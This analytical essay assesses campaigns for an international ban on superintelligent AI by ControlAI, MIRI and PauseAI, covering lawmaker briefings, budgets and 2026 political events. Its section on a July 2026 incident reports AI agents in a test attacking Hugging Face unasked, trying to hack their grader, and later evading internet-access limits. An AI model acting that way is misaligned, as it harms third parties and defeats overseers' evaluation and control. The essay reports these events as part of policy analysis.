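A ban would have to come from the officials who handle national security and foreign affairs. Miotti and colleagues think such officials rarely take a bold position on their own. They respond to colleagues, relatives, legislators, the news and voters, so ControlAI wants them to hear the warning from many sources. If only one small faction were asking for a ban, governments would ignore it. The warning also has to be about extinction, because a ban means giving up economic and military advantages, and officials who feel only a vague unease about AI will settle for half-measures.

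ControlAI has given up other work, and probably some allies, because of this view. One of its first three campaigns was against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction. In the United States, it says it doesn't support moratoriums on AI data centres, though their opponents might have been useful allies.

### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI's staff write to lawmakers they don't know, brief those who agree to meet, and end each briefing by asking for public support. Later they ask supporters for more, such as a speech or an amendment. Miotti and colleagues compare this to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many potential customers get through each stage and tries to raise the proportion. They contrast it with projects that depend on unusual talent. Yudkowsky and Soares can't publish a successful book every week, but ControlAI can ask a new graduate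 to raise one of the funnel's numbers.

ControlAI first counted signatures on a campaign statement. It then began counting speeches, articles and interviews in which a lawmaker it had briefed spoke about extinction or preventing superintelligence, excluding statements about AI and jobs. The British count was 21 when Miotti and colleagues published their plan.

The table gives the most recent figures for each country. ControlAI supplied nearly all of them.

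| Place | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 5 May 2026 | 125 signatories, more than 160 meetings |
| Canada | June 2026 | More than 120 MPs and senators briefed in just over nine months |
| Canada | August 2026 | More than 30 supporters of a separate Canadian statement |
| US | June 2026 | More than 100 members of Congress and staff briefed since mid-2025 |
| UK, US, Canada and Germany | August 2026 | More than 400 lawmakers briefed since November 2024 |

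The American figure includes staff, and the number of elected members is much smaller. Earlier in 2026, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices, with only about one employee on the work.

The best-documented results come from the UK. In May 2026 two members (one posting as lgonza) of Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, published an assessment of ControlAI's outreach to parliamentarians. They report that ControlAI began with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024 and had about three people working on outreach to UK lawmakers. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.

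Among lawmakers who met ControlAI and didn't already support its campaign, about 48.5% signed after the meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 78 signatures, so around 45 of the 125 lawmakers probably signed by email or before their meeting. The rate also covers only lawmakers who agreed to meet. Westminster has well over a thousand members, and those who ignored ControlAI's messages are probably harder to convince.

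Miotti and colleagues say the best proof that their method doesn't need exceptional staff is Canada, where one employee with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. But ControlAI says that employee, Samuel Buteau, had more than ten years' experience in AI research and had worked directly with Yoshua Bengio. He could therefore answer a senator's technical questions with an authority that few junior hires would have.

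Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who sits in the House of Lords, was now leading the British campaign. A former MP probably knows many people at Westminster, so any further British success will be weaker evidence that the method works without insiders.

### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

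The Torchbearer assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it is among the fastest and most efficient. The assessors disclose that ControlAI staff helped to found their group and commented on the draft, and much of their data came from ControlAI. They are therefore not fully independent, but they published enough figures for a reader to check the comparison.

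ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and is probably the most similar of the eight, gained about 45, but its total covers only Westminster. Counting only MPs, both gained about 35 a year. ControlAI won the support of around 46 MPs in 16 months, and Zero Hour won 192 in five and a half years. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year.

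ControlAI's cause was much less familiar than those of Zero Hour and the People's Pledge. Zero Hour started after Parliament had set a net zero target and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had wealthy, well-connected organisers, a sympathetic press and a poll showing 61% public support. When ControlAI began its outreach, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US Representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI. ControlAI's speed is impressive for three people with a strange-sounding message, but whether it outpaced the other campaigns depends on which lawmakers one counts.

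ControlAI's reach into the executive is much smaller. The assessors found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had also briefed the Prime Minister's office. The assessors point out that industry concentrates on ministers while ControlAI concentrates on ordinary members of Parliament, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. But by ControlAI's own theory, ministers and their officials would have to negotiate a ban.

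### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

The British statement notes that scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and it declares that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't ask for a ban or a treaty, so a lawmaker who wanted companies to build superintelligence under strict government licences could sign it honestly.

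According to its *Campaign Statement* page for the UK, ControlAI publishes each supporter's name and face, so signing may embarrass a politician whose colleagues find the subject ridiculous. But a signature doesn't oblige anyone to vote for a bill, defy a party leader or accept slower economic growth.

Canadian supporters commit to more, because their version of the statement says that Canada should negotiate an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. By August 2026, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page counted more than 30 Canadian supporters. The statement's page lists 13, one of whom signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The larger total probably includes every Bloc MP, so more than half of that total may come from one party's decision.

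Some supporters do go further. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, one of the British signatories, drafted an amendment with ControlAI's help that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, a small national version of MIRI's off switch. Eleven other MPs co-sponsored it, about a quarter as many as had signed the statement, though few amendments collect many sponsors. In September Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill to prohibit superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government wouldn't support it but was exploring narrower measures.

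### The $50 million plan

Miotti and colleagues estimate that with $50 million a year ControlAI would have about a 10% chance of securing an international ban within a few years. They call the $50 million figure very rough and say it could be between $30 million and $80 million. With a budget of around $500 million, they put the chance at about 30%.

They divide the $50 million mostly into people, and give a sum only for advertising.

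| Work | What the budget would pay for |
|---|---|
| US Congress | About 18 full-time advocates |
| US state legislatures | About 6 staff in a few important states |
| UK | More than three times the present effort |
| Other G7 countries and the EU | The present British effort, repeated in each |
| Advertising | $16 million for advertising space and about 6 marketing staff |
| Local groups, policy drafting, and outreach to journalists and other public figures | Enough staff to do each properly, with no number given |

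The British team has about three people, so the first five rows add up to very roughly 60 staff. At a guessed $200,000 each, they would cost $12 million, or $28 million with the advertising. The remaining $22 million would have to cover the last row, the managers, and higher pay to attract good people, with principal staff earning about $350,000.

With 18 advocates, each would have about 30 members of Congress to brief, which is easily manageable in the three to six months that Miotti and colleagues allow. It is less certain that they would get to see the members themselves, and Miotti and colleagues admit that the advocates might spend much of their time with staffers instead.

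The advertising estimate assumes a price of about $9 per thousand YouTube views, so $16 million buys about 1.8 billion views. At $3 per thousand it would buy 5.3 billion, and at $23 it would buy 700 million. Miotti and colleagues assume that 60% of the advertising money goes to the United States, but they don't make clear whether the $16 million is the whole advertising budget or just the American part. If it is the whole budget, Americans would see only about 1.1 billion of the 1.8 billion views. If it is the American part, advertising would take more than half of the $50 million.

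Even 800 million views would show every American adult the adverts only about three times. Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it, so they would probably target a smaller group. For example, they could reach a tenth of adults about 30 times each. They also hope to expand ControlAI's mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2% of subscribers currently act when ControlAI emails them. At that rate, 2 million subscribers would make 40,000 calls or send 40,000 messages to lawmakers for each request. Candidates might notice if those came from a few swing states.

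The 10% has a much weaker basis than the advertising figures. Miotti and colleagues say it comes mostly from gut feeling, after considering six barriers:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its cautious estimates, such as views per dollar, turn out to be right.
3. The approach works at this scale, and donors keep paying if it takes more than a year.
4. Extinction from AI becomes one of the ten most prominent issues in the United States and two or three other major countries.
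5. Governments act on a correct understanding of the danger, without getting distracted.
6. The major powers, including the US and China, join and enforce a ban, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

If the six barriers were equally hard, ControlAI would need a 68% chance of passing each one, given that it had passed those before, to have a 10% chance overall. At 50% each, the overall chance would be 1.6%. The barriers aren't equally hard, and the sixth looks much harder than the rest. If ControlAI had a 20% chance of passing the sixth, its chances on the other five would have to average 87% for the same 10% overall.

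One author explained in the comments that two of them had guessed separately and both arrived at about 10% and 30%. This author had started by estimating the chance of overcoming each barrier, but stopped out of worry that listing more barriers would arbitrarily lower the total. The exercise still made the final guess a little lower. The worry is reasonable, since anyone can split one obstacle into three without raising the chance of overcoming each part. But people who avoid multiplying can also forget how many things have to go right.

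ControlAI's two guesses imply that raising the budget from $50 million to $500 million triples the chance, so each doubling raises it by about 40%. In the earlier power-curve model, this gives persuasion an elasticity of about 0.48, well above the invented 0.3. If verification research kept its invented elasticity of 0.1, the best share for persuasion would rise from 75% to 83%. The guesses therefore support spending most of the budget on persuasion, but they give no reason to spend nothing on verification.

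### Objections to the plan

Readers first criticised the plan's estimates. Its title originally offered a 10% chance of a ban for $50 million a year. Critics complained that the plan didn't explain its figures, such as why $500 million a year would give a 30% chance and not 3% or 0.3%. One thought ControlAI was enormously overestimating its chances and wanted evidence, such as annual reports, that it had correctly predicted its own costs and results. Others replied that people in the same online community give gut-feeling probabilities all the time. ControlAI changed the title. The request for past forecasts seems fair, and ControlAI could meet it fairly easily because it already counts meetings and signatures.

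Another reader asked how many meetings with members of Congress the third, fourth and fifth advocates would get, given that the first had got 18 with hardly any help. Miotti expected new staff to do at least as well as the first ones had at the same stage, because they would have better materials and could point to dozens of supporters in other countries. Each lawmaker who signs also makes it easier for the next to sign. He thought the main risk was hiring and training people badly.

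Canada provides some evidence that early support makes later support easier to win, since ControlAI had British signatures to show there and briefed lawmakers quickly. But the members of Congress who agree early are likely to be the most interested ones, so later advocates will have a harder time and support can stop growing after a fast start. The 18th advocate's results would be better evidence of this than the third's, but ControlAI can't observe them without most of the money.

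One reader objected that the plan spreads its money over too many countries. The reader wanted at least 90% of ControlAI's growth to be in the United States, arguing that Congress mostly treats European AI laws with derision and that American voters pay little attention to foreign politics. ControlAI replied that two or three very motivated middle powers could start negotiations and leave Washington to take them over. It wants to try many countries because it can't tell in advance which will respond. This is a reasonable way to look for a first country to champion a halt, though a halt still needs the US and China. The G7 countries in the plan are the powerful ones that ControlAI is confident it can influence democratically, and they don't include China.

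The most serious objection to warning powerful people about AI was that they may build it anyway. Elon Musk heard that AI might be dangerous and helped to start OpenAI, and worried researchers later founded Anthropic. The critic thought powerful people will always find AI tempting because it increases their power. Politicians' job is to gain power, the critic argued, so if ControlAI convinces them that superintelligence is real, they might race to build it for military and social control. The critic therefore wanted campaigners to build a movement strong enough to overrule most people in power.

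Miotti and colleagues argue that superintelligence differs from other sources of power because it would escape its makers' control and probably kill them. In their account, Altman and Amodei carried on with their usual work after hearing about the danger. Altman, an entrepreneur, started a company, and Amodei, an AI researcher, did AI research. Decisions in a democracy involve many people and should be more cautious. Miotti and colleagues also expect little organised opposition, since almost nobody wants to die, so they think a $50 million campaign might succeed even though the two sides in American fights over abortion or marijuana spend hundreds of millions.

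That answer works only for politicians who accept the whole argument. Someone who believes that superintelligence would be very powerful, but not that it would escape control, has a reason to race to build it, and the claim about power is easier to believe. One reader pointed out that politics had limited nuclear weapons fairly well, and another replied that politics had also created them. ControlAI insists on teaching the danger of extinction specifically, which should reduce the risk that half-informed governments race, but it can't ensure that a defence ministry remembers that part of the briefing.

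The author's last reply was that any serious ban requires mass awareness, so ControlAI has to take the chance that awareness backfires. That chance is acceptable to someone who thinks everyone will die without a ban, but not to someone who puts the risk at 10%, for whom a campaign that accelerates the race might do more harm than leaving the subject alone.

Readers also expected AI companies to spend more on lobbying if ControlAI grew. The authors thought the companies would lobby hard in any case. The companies already spend on the order of hundreds of millions of dollars, so they couldn't easily multiply their spending by a hundred, as ControlAI could. This is a good point about proportions, but companies that can already spend that much hardly need to multiply it.

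### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI agrees with the critic that a campaign needs power among ordinary people, but its argument doesn't depend on leaders wanting superintelligence for themselves. It thinks a lawmaker may be fully convinced and still do nothing, because no constituency rewards action.

An invented example shows why this might be so. Suppose a lawmaker values preventing extinction at 1,000 points and thinks her support has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive. If she puts the risk at 1%, her support is worth 0.001 points. If a briefing convinces her that the risk is 50%, it is worth 0.05. Suppose she also counts the embarrassment of signing a statement as a loss of 0.01 points, and sponsoring a bill against her party's wishes as a loss of 1 point. The briefing would persuade her to sign but not to sponsor the bill, because even if she were certain of the risk,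 her support would be worth only 0.1 points. She would need voters or donors who could make up the difference.

Some politicians act on principle even when it hurts them politically, and a few sponsors are enough to start a debate. ControlAI would add that each signature makes the subject more respectable, and so makes it less risky for everyone else to support. But both theories predict that about half of briefed lawmakers might sign a mild statement. The theories differ on whether the same lawmakers would then do something politically risky, and the British signatures don't show whether they would.

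The campaign for a European referendum fits PauseAI's theory well. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs voted for one against their party's instructions. They already knew about the European Union, and they had voters, newspapers and colleagues on their side. They may also have held strong views of their own, so the vote doesn't prove that public support moved them.

ControlAI's figures suggest that the active constituency for a halt is still small. Of its 180,000 subscribers, about 30,000 had contacted a lawmaker and about 2,000 were willing to give five minutes a week. Dozens attended its first in-person events. British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, but the Torchbearer assessors credit these with only about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures. The emails may have had other effects, such as making a lawmaker more willing to meet, but they did not yet threaten anyone's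 seat.

PauseAI tries to build that constituency through local groups and protests. Its volunteers have protested outside AI companies' offices and at international meetings, including the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. MIRI decided not to organise protests because other groups were better at it, which leaves protesting largely to PauseAI.

PauseAI has run on about $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026, or very roughly $200,000 a year. MIRI plans to spend about 40 times that annual amount in 2026. Part of the difference is that PauseAI relies on volunteers, though the organisers who recruit and train protesters are often paid. PauseAI has also had trouble raising money. In theory a mass movement could support itself, since 10,000 people giving $15 a month would provide $1.8 million a year. PauseAI hasn't come close to that, perhaps because few people care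 enough about a halt to pay for it, or because an organisation needs money to find the people who do.

ControlAI asks for individual gifts of $100,000 or more and wasn't equipped to accept small ones when it published its plan. One reader of the plan thought this was a mistake, because small donors would give ControlAI democratic legitimacy as well as money.

Critics of public protest worry that a small crowd can show politicians how few voters care. Angry or theatrical protest may also tie the issue to one side of politics, and a halt needs support from both. Miotti and colleagues cite environmentalism as a warning. They think it gathered people with many different grievances, lost its focus, and ended up opposing useful measures such as nuclear power. A movement that welcomes anyone who dislikes AI could develop in the same way.

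Having many supporters doesn't guarantee commitments from politicians. Before the 2024 election, Greenpeace UK collected almost 224,000 pledges from voters and trained 2,500 volunteers, but its supporters sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates. The Torchbearer assessors take this as an argument for briefing lawmakers directly. However, in a campaign that began in 2005, Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion for a climate law, which Parliament passed in 2008. That campaign had an advantage PauseAI lacks, because most people already accepted that climate change was real.

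These criticisms are stronger against bad protests than against organising in general. ControlAI's plan includes local groups, a mailing list of 2 million and pressure in swing states, which would give lawmakers a reason to act on what they already know. So ControlAI, too, seems to doubt that briefings are enough, though it thinks awareness should come first.

### What they do about verification

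ControlAI's plan allocates no money to verification research, even at budgets of $500 million or $1 billion. With $500 million, ControlAI would like to fund other organisations, including ones working directly on international coordination, and some of that money might reach verification work. But nearly all the uses it describes for the money it would spend itself are ways to reach and persuade people.

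How ControlAI would spend $1 billion a year is better evidence of its priorities than its present budget. A group of fewer than 15 people might leave out verification only because it can't do everything, but a group with $1 billion a year could hire every specialist in the field and still run a very large advertising campaign. Miotti and colleagues seem to think either that existing verification methods are good enough to start with, or that governments will pay for better ones once they want a ban.

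ControlAI does ask governments to verify, and its Canadian statement calls for a "trust but verify" regime. Miotti expects a coalition of countries to enforce a ban with inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring, as countries have done for nuclear weapons. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told a committee of the House of Commons of Canada that an agreement should also restrict and monitor precursors such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their more capable successors. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would have Britain monitor and restrict such precursors at home.

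These are demands for verification that someone else has to work out how to meet. Monitoring precursors means finding out what researchers are doing on small clusters of chips, the part of the problem for which MIRI's researchers have the fewest solutions. ControlAI's policy staff write legal definitions, treaty outlines and national bills, and they promise to explain to American officials how an agreement could be enforced. They depend on work like that of MIRI's Technical Governance Team for the engineering. Bourgon of MIRI has already testified in the series of Canadian hearings that ControlAI helped to bring about.

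PauseAI depends even more on other people's research. Its proposed treaty would set up an international agency to enforce the pause and have governments track the chips used for AI, but with about $200,000 a year, PauseAI couldn't pay for experiments on data centre hardware. Its lack of such experiments is therefore weak evidence that it considers verification easy. Volunteers can protest or visit lawmakers without laboratories or secure chips, so PauseAI might work on persuasion even if it thought verification research was as scarce as persuasion.

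## Does campaigning create the political will for a halt?

MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI put persuasion first because they think it can make governments want a halt. But governments might come to want one largely without campaigners' help, if voters become alarmed as AI takes jobs and behaves more like a person, or if an accident frightens leaders into acting. An organisation that expected either would have less reason to buy advertising and more reason to draft treaties and pay for inspection methods.

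### What MIRI's book did

MIRI's biggest campaign so far promoted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI reports that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction bestseller list and that the authors' interviews have had millions of views. Some journalists called it essential reading and others dismissed it. Its endorsers included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, the actress Whoopi Goldberg, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The range of endorsers probably matters more than the sales rank, because a halt needs support from both American parties.

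These figures measure attention. A bestseller list ranks a book against the others on sale that week and doesn't show how many buyers already agreed with it. Millions of views may include the same few hundred thousand people watching several interviews.

MIRI's most important claim is that "various" members of Congress said the book had a valuable impact on their thinking. It also says its conversations with policymakers were more productive at the end of 2025 than a year earlier. These claims come from MIRI's own fundraising appeal, which doesn't name the members or say what they did next. Politicians also tend to be polite to authors they meet. MIRI added that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence or to know how much of this would lead to action. A member who cited the book and then sponsored a bill against the wishes of party leaders would be much better evidence.

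### Which messages change minds

Campaigners argue about tone more often than they measure its effect. One supporter of MIRI's new strategy thought Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* didn't sound professional enough, and that a calmer style would make his audience more receptive. The Existential Risk Observatory had measured the article's effect on readers, and one of its members said the numbers were "actually pretty good". The Observatory isn't neutral, because it wants the public to worry about extinction, but its measurement is still better evidence than one supporter's opinion.

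A convincing test of whether an article changes opinions would need a lot of people. Suppose researchers show an article to one random group and nothing to another, and about half of each group says that AI could cause human extinction. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the researchers couldn't reliably tell an article that changed five minds in a hundred from one that changed none. With 1,600 in each group, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. The researchers would also have to ask again months later, because a change of opinion that fades within a day won't affect how people vote.

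One critic of MIRI, who also thinks alignment is hard, believes that Yudkowsky's near-certainty about disaster has seriously harmed the cause. In the critic's view, readers who find a hole in his technical argument conclude that the risk must be about 10%. They then argue about whether alignment is possible, the critic adds, when they should be asking how likely it is on the present rushed path. The critic would tell people that nobody knows how hard the problem is, that estimates by people who have worked on it range from very low to very high, and that humans tend to get difficult things wrong on the first try.

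On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders gave a warning on the US Senate floor that was closer to the critic's message than to MIRI's. He called AI a national emergency and said he would "be rather safe than sorry", according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. Sanders wants a ban and seems to think a one in ten chance is reason enough. This is some evidence against Duleba's view that politicians must first accept that everyone would die, though one senator's speech doesn't settle which message works better on voters.

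### Alarm that nobody has to organise

Some people who want a treaty expect the public to be persuaded mostly by AI itself. They argue that people will watch AI take jobs, and that systems that seem human will remind them of strange humans, whom people have learned to fear over a very long history. They think governments will then want to act, so the useful work now is to have an agreement ready for them to sign.

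The main reply is that the alarm may come too late, as some supporters of the argument accept. A system that can do most people's jobs is already close to one that could take control, and international agreements are slow. A frightened president might have time only for an executive order. That could still help, because only China is close to the United States in AI, and the two governments might extend an American slowdown into a joint pause if they talked quickly. But the argument then depends on them negotiating well within a few months.

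Some of the expected alarm has appeared. In his speech, Sanders cited polls in which 70% of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and 81% said Congress wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. He also said 46 of 47 communities that voted on the question had chosen to stop or limit new data centres.

These numbers are less useful to a campaign for a halt than they seem. In *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, Koonin (2026) observes that American resistance is overwhelmingly about how people use AI and how much energy it needs. Few of the people who object to AI in hiring or policing are asking the United States to give up its lead in AI development. Someone who votes against a local data centre may not mind the company building it in the next county.

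Sanders's own record suggests a more hopeful reading. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he and other lawmakers proposed a moratorium on new data centres earlier in 2026, before he called for a legal limit on AI capabilities. Local complaints about data centres may have given him an audience for the larger demand. He still had to hear the case about extinction from someone, and in his speech he credited scientists and the heads of AI companies.

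### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes the agents as attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and trying to hack the program grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

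The attack was close to the event Bourgon had hoped MIRI would be ready for, an alarming failure that people survive. The agents cooperated to pursue a goal their makers hadn't set, so the attack resembled what alignment pessimists had predicted more than an ordinary software fault would have.

AI companies reacted first. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools after an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic later delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a post by Amodei that Common Dreams reproduced in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

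Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons in his essay of 12 September for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

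Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the access of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI posted that "Dario is right", though Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this does not endorse any particular policy.

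Amodei wrote that the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study. If he is describing his own thinking accurately, changes in the models did more to shift it than three years of campaigning for a pause. A chief executive has reasons not to credit his critics, but his two stated reasons were plausible, and he had written about the risks for years without asking for a slowdown.

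### What governments did

The US government's main response was an accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

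Four days earlier the White House had announced a dialogue with China, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel through which each country can tell the other about AI incidents. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, not just for machines smarter than people. The Chinese government calls the talks an AI dialogue in its statement. Both governments say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

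On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Later that month Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

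Neither leader has shown any wish to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". In November Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he called "almost completely good". By then, governments had been dealing with AI incidents for four months. In his December speech, Sanders said that an OpenAI agent had hacked into Australia's healthcare system, and he quoted the British prime minister as saying that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined.

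The incidents of 2026 changed companies' behaviour within weeks and governments' statements within months, but they didn't make either of the two governments that matter most want a halt. The incidents may have been too small, since Trump could reasonably say that the country had come through them. If so, supporters of the incident theory would have to hope for one that is much worse but still survivable, and nobody can arrange for that.

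Nuclear weapons are the usual example of a danger that became obvious, and even there agreement was slow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. They signed it less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis and soon after setting up a hotline, much as Washington and Beijing are now doing for AI. But their diplomats had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, so they had something to sign when their leaders became willing. The case fits both the incident theory and the argument for having a treaty ready.

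### Which steps campaigners can claim

Campaigners can rarely prove that they caused a political decision, because incidents, insiders' warnings and their own work all reach politicians at the same time. But if the content of a decision follows the demands of AI companies, groups that wanted something else probably had little influence on it.

| Step in 2026 | Likely main cause | Campaigners' claim |
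|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Agents that escaped their makers' control | Weak |
| Amodei's call for pacing | The July attack and faster progress | Weak |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Incidents, and a wider effort to improve relations | Weak |
| White House accord | Incidents and the companies' own proposals | Weak |
| British bill to prohibit superintelligence | ControlAI's drafting and lobbying | Strong |
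| US bill to ban superintelligence | Incidents, together with a demand campaigners had made for years | Moderate |

In the United States, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human abilities and make companies suspend advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. It would also allow the government to break up companies that disobeyed and imprison their executives for decades. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) shows Sanders speaking eight days before the proposal at the Pro-Human Assembly, a conference on AI legislation in Washington.

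Common Dreams links the bill to the run of incidents at AI companies. Those incidents probably explain the bill's timing, but not why it bans superintelligence. Someone who knew only about the attack on Hugging Face might have asked for better security, larger fines or limits on autonomous agents. Campaigners had spent years asking for a ban on superintelligence specifically, and the companies don't want one. It is therefore plausible that the demand for a ban came from campaigners and that the incidents made it urgent. No published record shows which campaigners, if any, helped to write the bill.

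Incidents and campaigning could both matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an incident that frightens leaders, and governments want a halt only after such an incident. If one happens, the chance that they want a halt is 10% if nobody has briefed the leaders and 20% if campaigners have. Campaigning then raises W, the chance that governments want a halt, from 5% to 10%. An observer would credit the incident, although in half the cases where governments want a halt, they wouldn't have wanted one without the campaign.

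Britain is a small test of this idea, and the result isn't encouraging. When the attack happened, the lawmakers ControlAI had signed up before July already had an explanation for it, but the government declined to back a ban. However, the idea would predict a stronger response only where campaigners had briefed the people who decide, and ControlAI had hardly reached ministers.

Campaigners are also useful after an incident, because the public may not learn what happened. Hugging Face was the victim of the July incident, but Outlook India said it involved an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* called it an "experiment". A reader of either article might think that two companies had run a test with a surprising result, and so see little reason to support a treaty. MIRI's news service could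 correct such mistakes more quickly than another book could.

The most influential explanations of AI's dangers in 2026 may have come from inside the companies. Alberto credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with bringing fears about AI into the mainstream in September. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay, asked how many more warnings from leading scientists and engineers lawmakers needed, and called for an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by helping worried employees speak out than by making the same argument themselves.

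Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Supporters would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a Trump veto. A bill with progressive sponsors could also make the issue partisan, as MIRI's early critics feared, though Bannon's support for MIRI's book suggests that this hasn't entirely happened yet.

### Do governments gain too much to stop?

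All three explanations assume that a government which understood the danger would want to halt. Koonin, a physicist who was an under secretary in the US Department of Energy and chief scientist of the oil company BP, doubts this. He thinks countries keep agreements while the burden is small and break them when it becomes large. His main example is climate policy, where governments have repeatedly signed agreements and then missed or revised their targets. The costs of cutting emissions are immediate and fall on particular industries, while the benefits come later and go to everyone, including countries that did nothing.

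Koonin expects AI to be even harder to limit than nuclear weapons. A lead in AI gives a country military and intelligence advantages as well as economic ones, so the temptation to cheat grows as the technology improves. Limits on AI would also have more opponents, because oncologists, farmers, teachers and software developers all benefit from it, and Koonin doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely. He therefore wants the United States to keep its lead and seek only narrow international agreements, such as a ban on AI that designs biological weapons.

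One online critic of a global pause argues that nobody sold nuclear weapons for profit, while companies sell AI for coding and drug research. Countries also had little reason to build ever larger bombs once they could destroy an enemy's cities, but no such point exists for intelligence. The critic expects a pause to become more painful every year as more people come to depend on AI. If so, waiting for job losses to alarm the public would make a pause more painful, because the economy would depend more on AI by then.

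The behaviour of AI companies in 2026 supports much of this. Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time to work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also wants to keep advanced chips from China. Those conditions make pacing acceptable in Washington and help explain why Beijing saw it as a way to hold China back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November), he called for laws on testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself, but described a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

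Anthropic may not support even this much in practice. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that the company had so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override some state laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong rules but hopes he is wrong. Amodei has promised to make the new laws one of his top priorities, so Anthropic's lobbying in 2027 will show whether Bullock is right.

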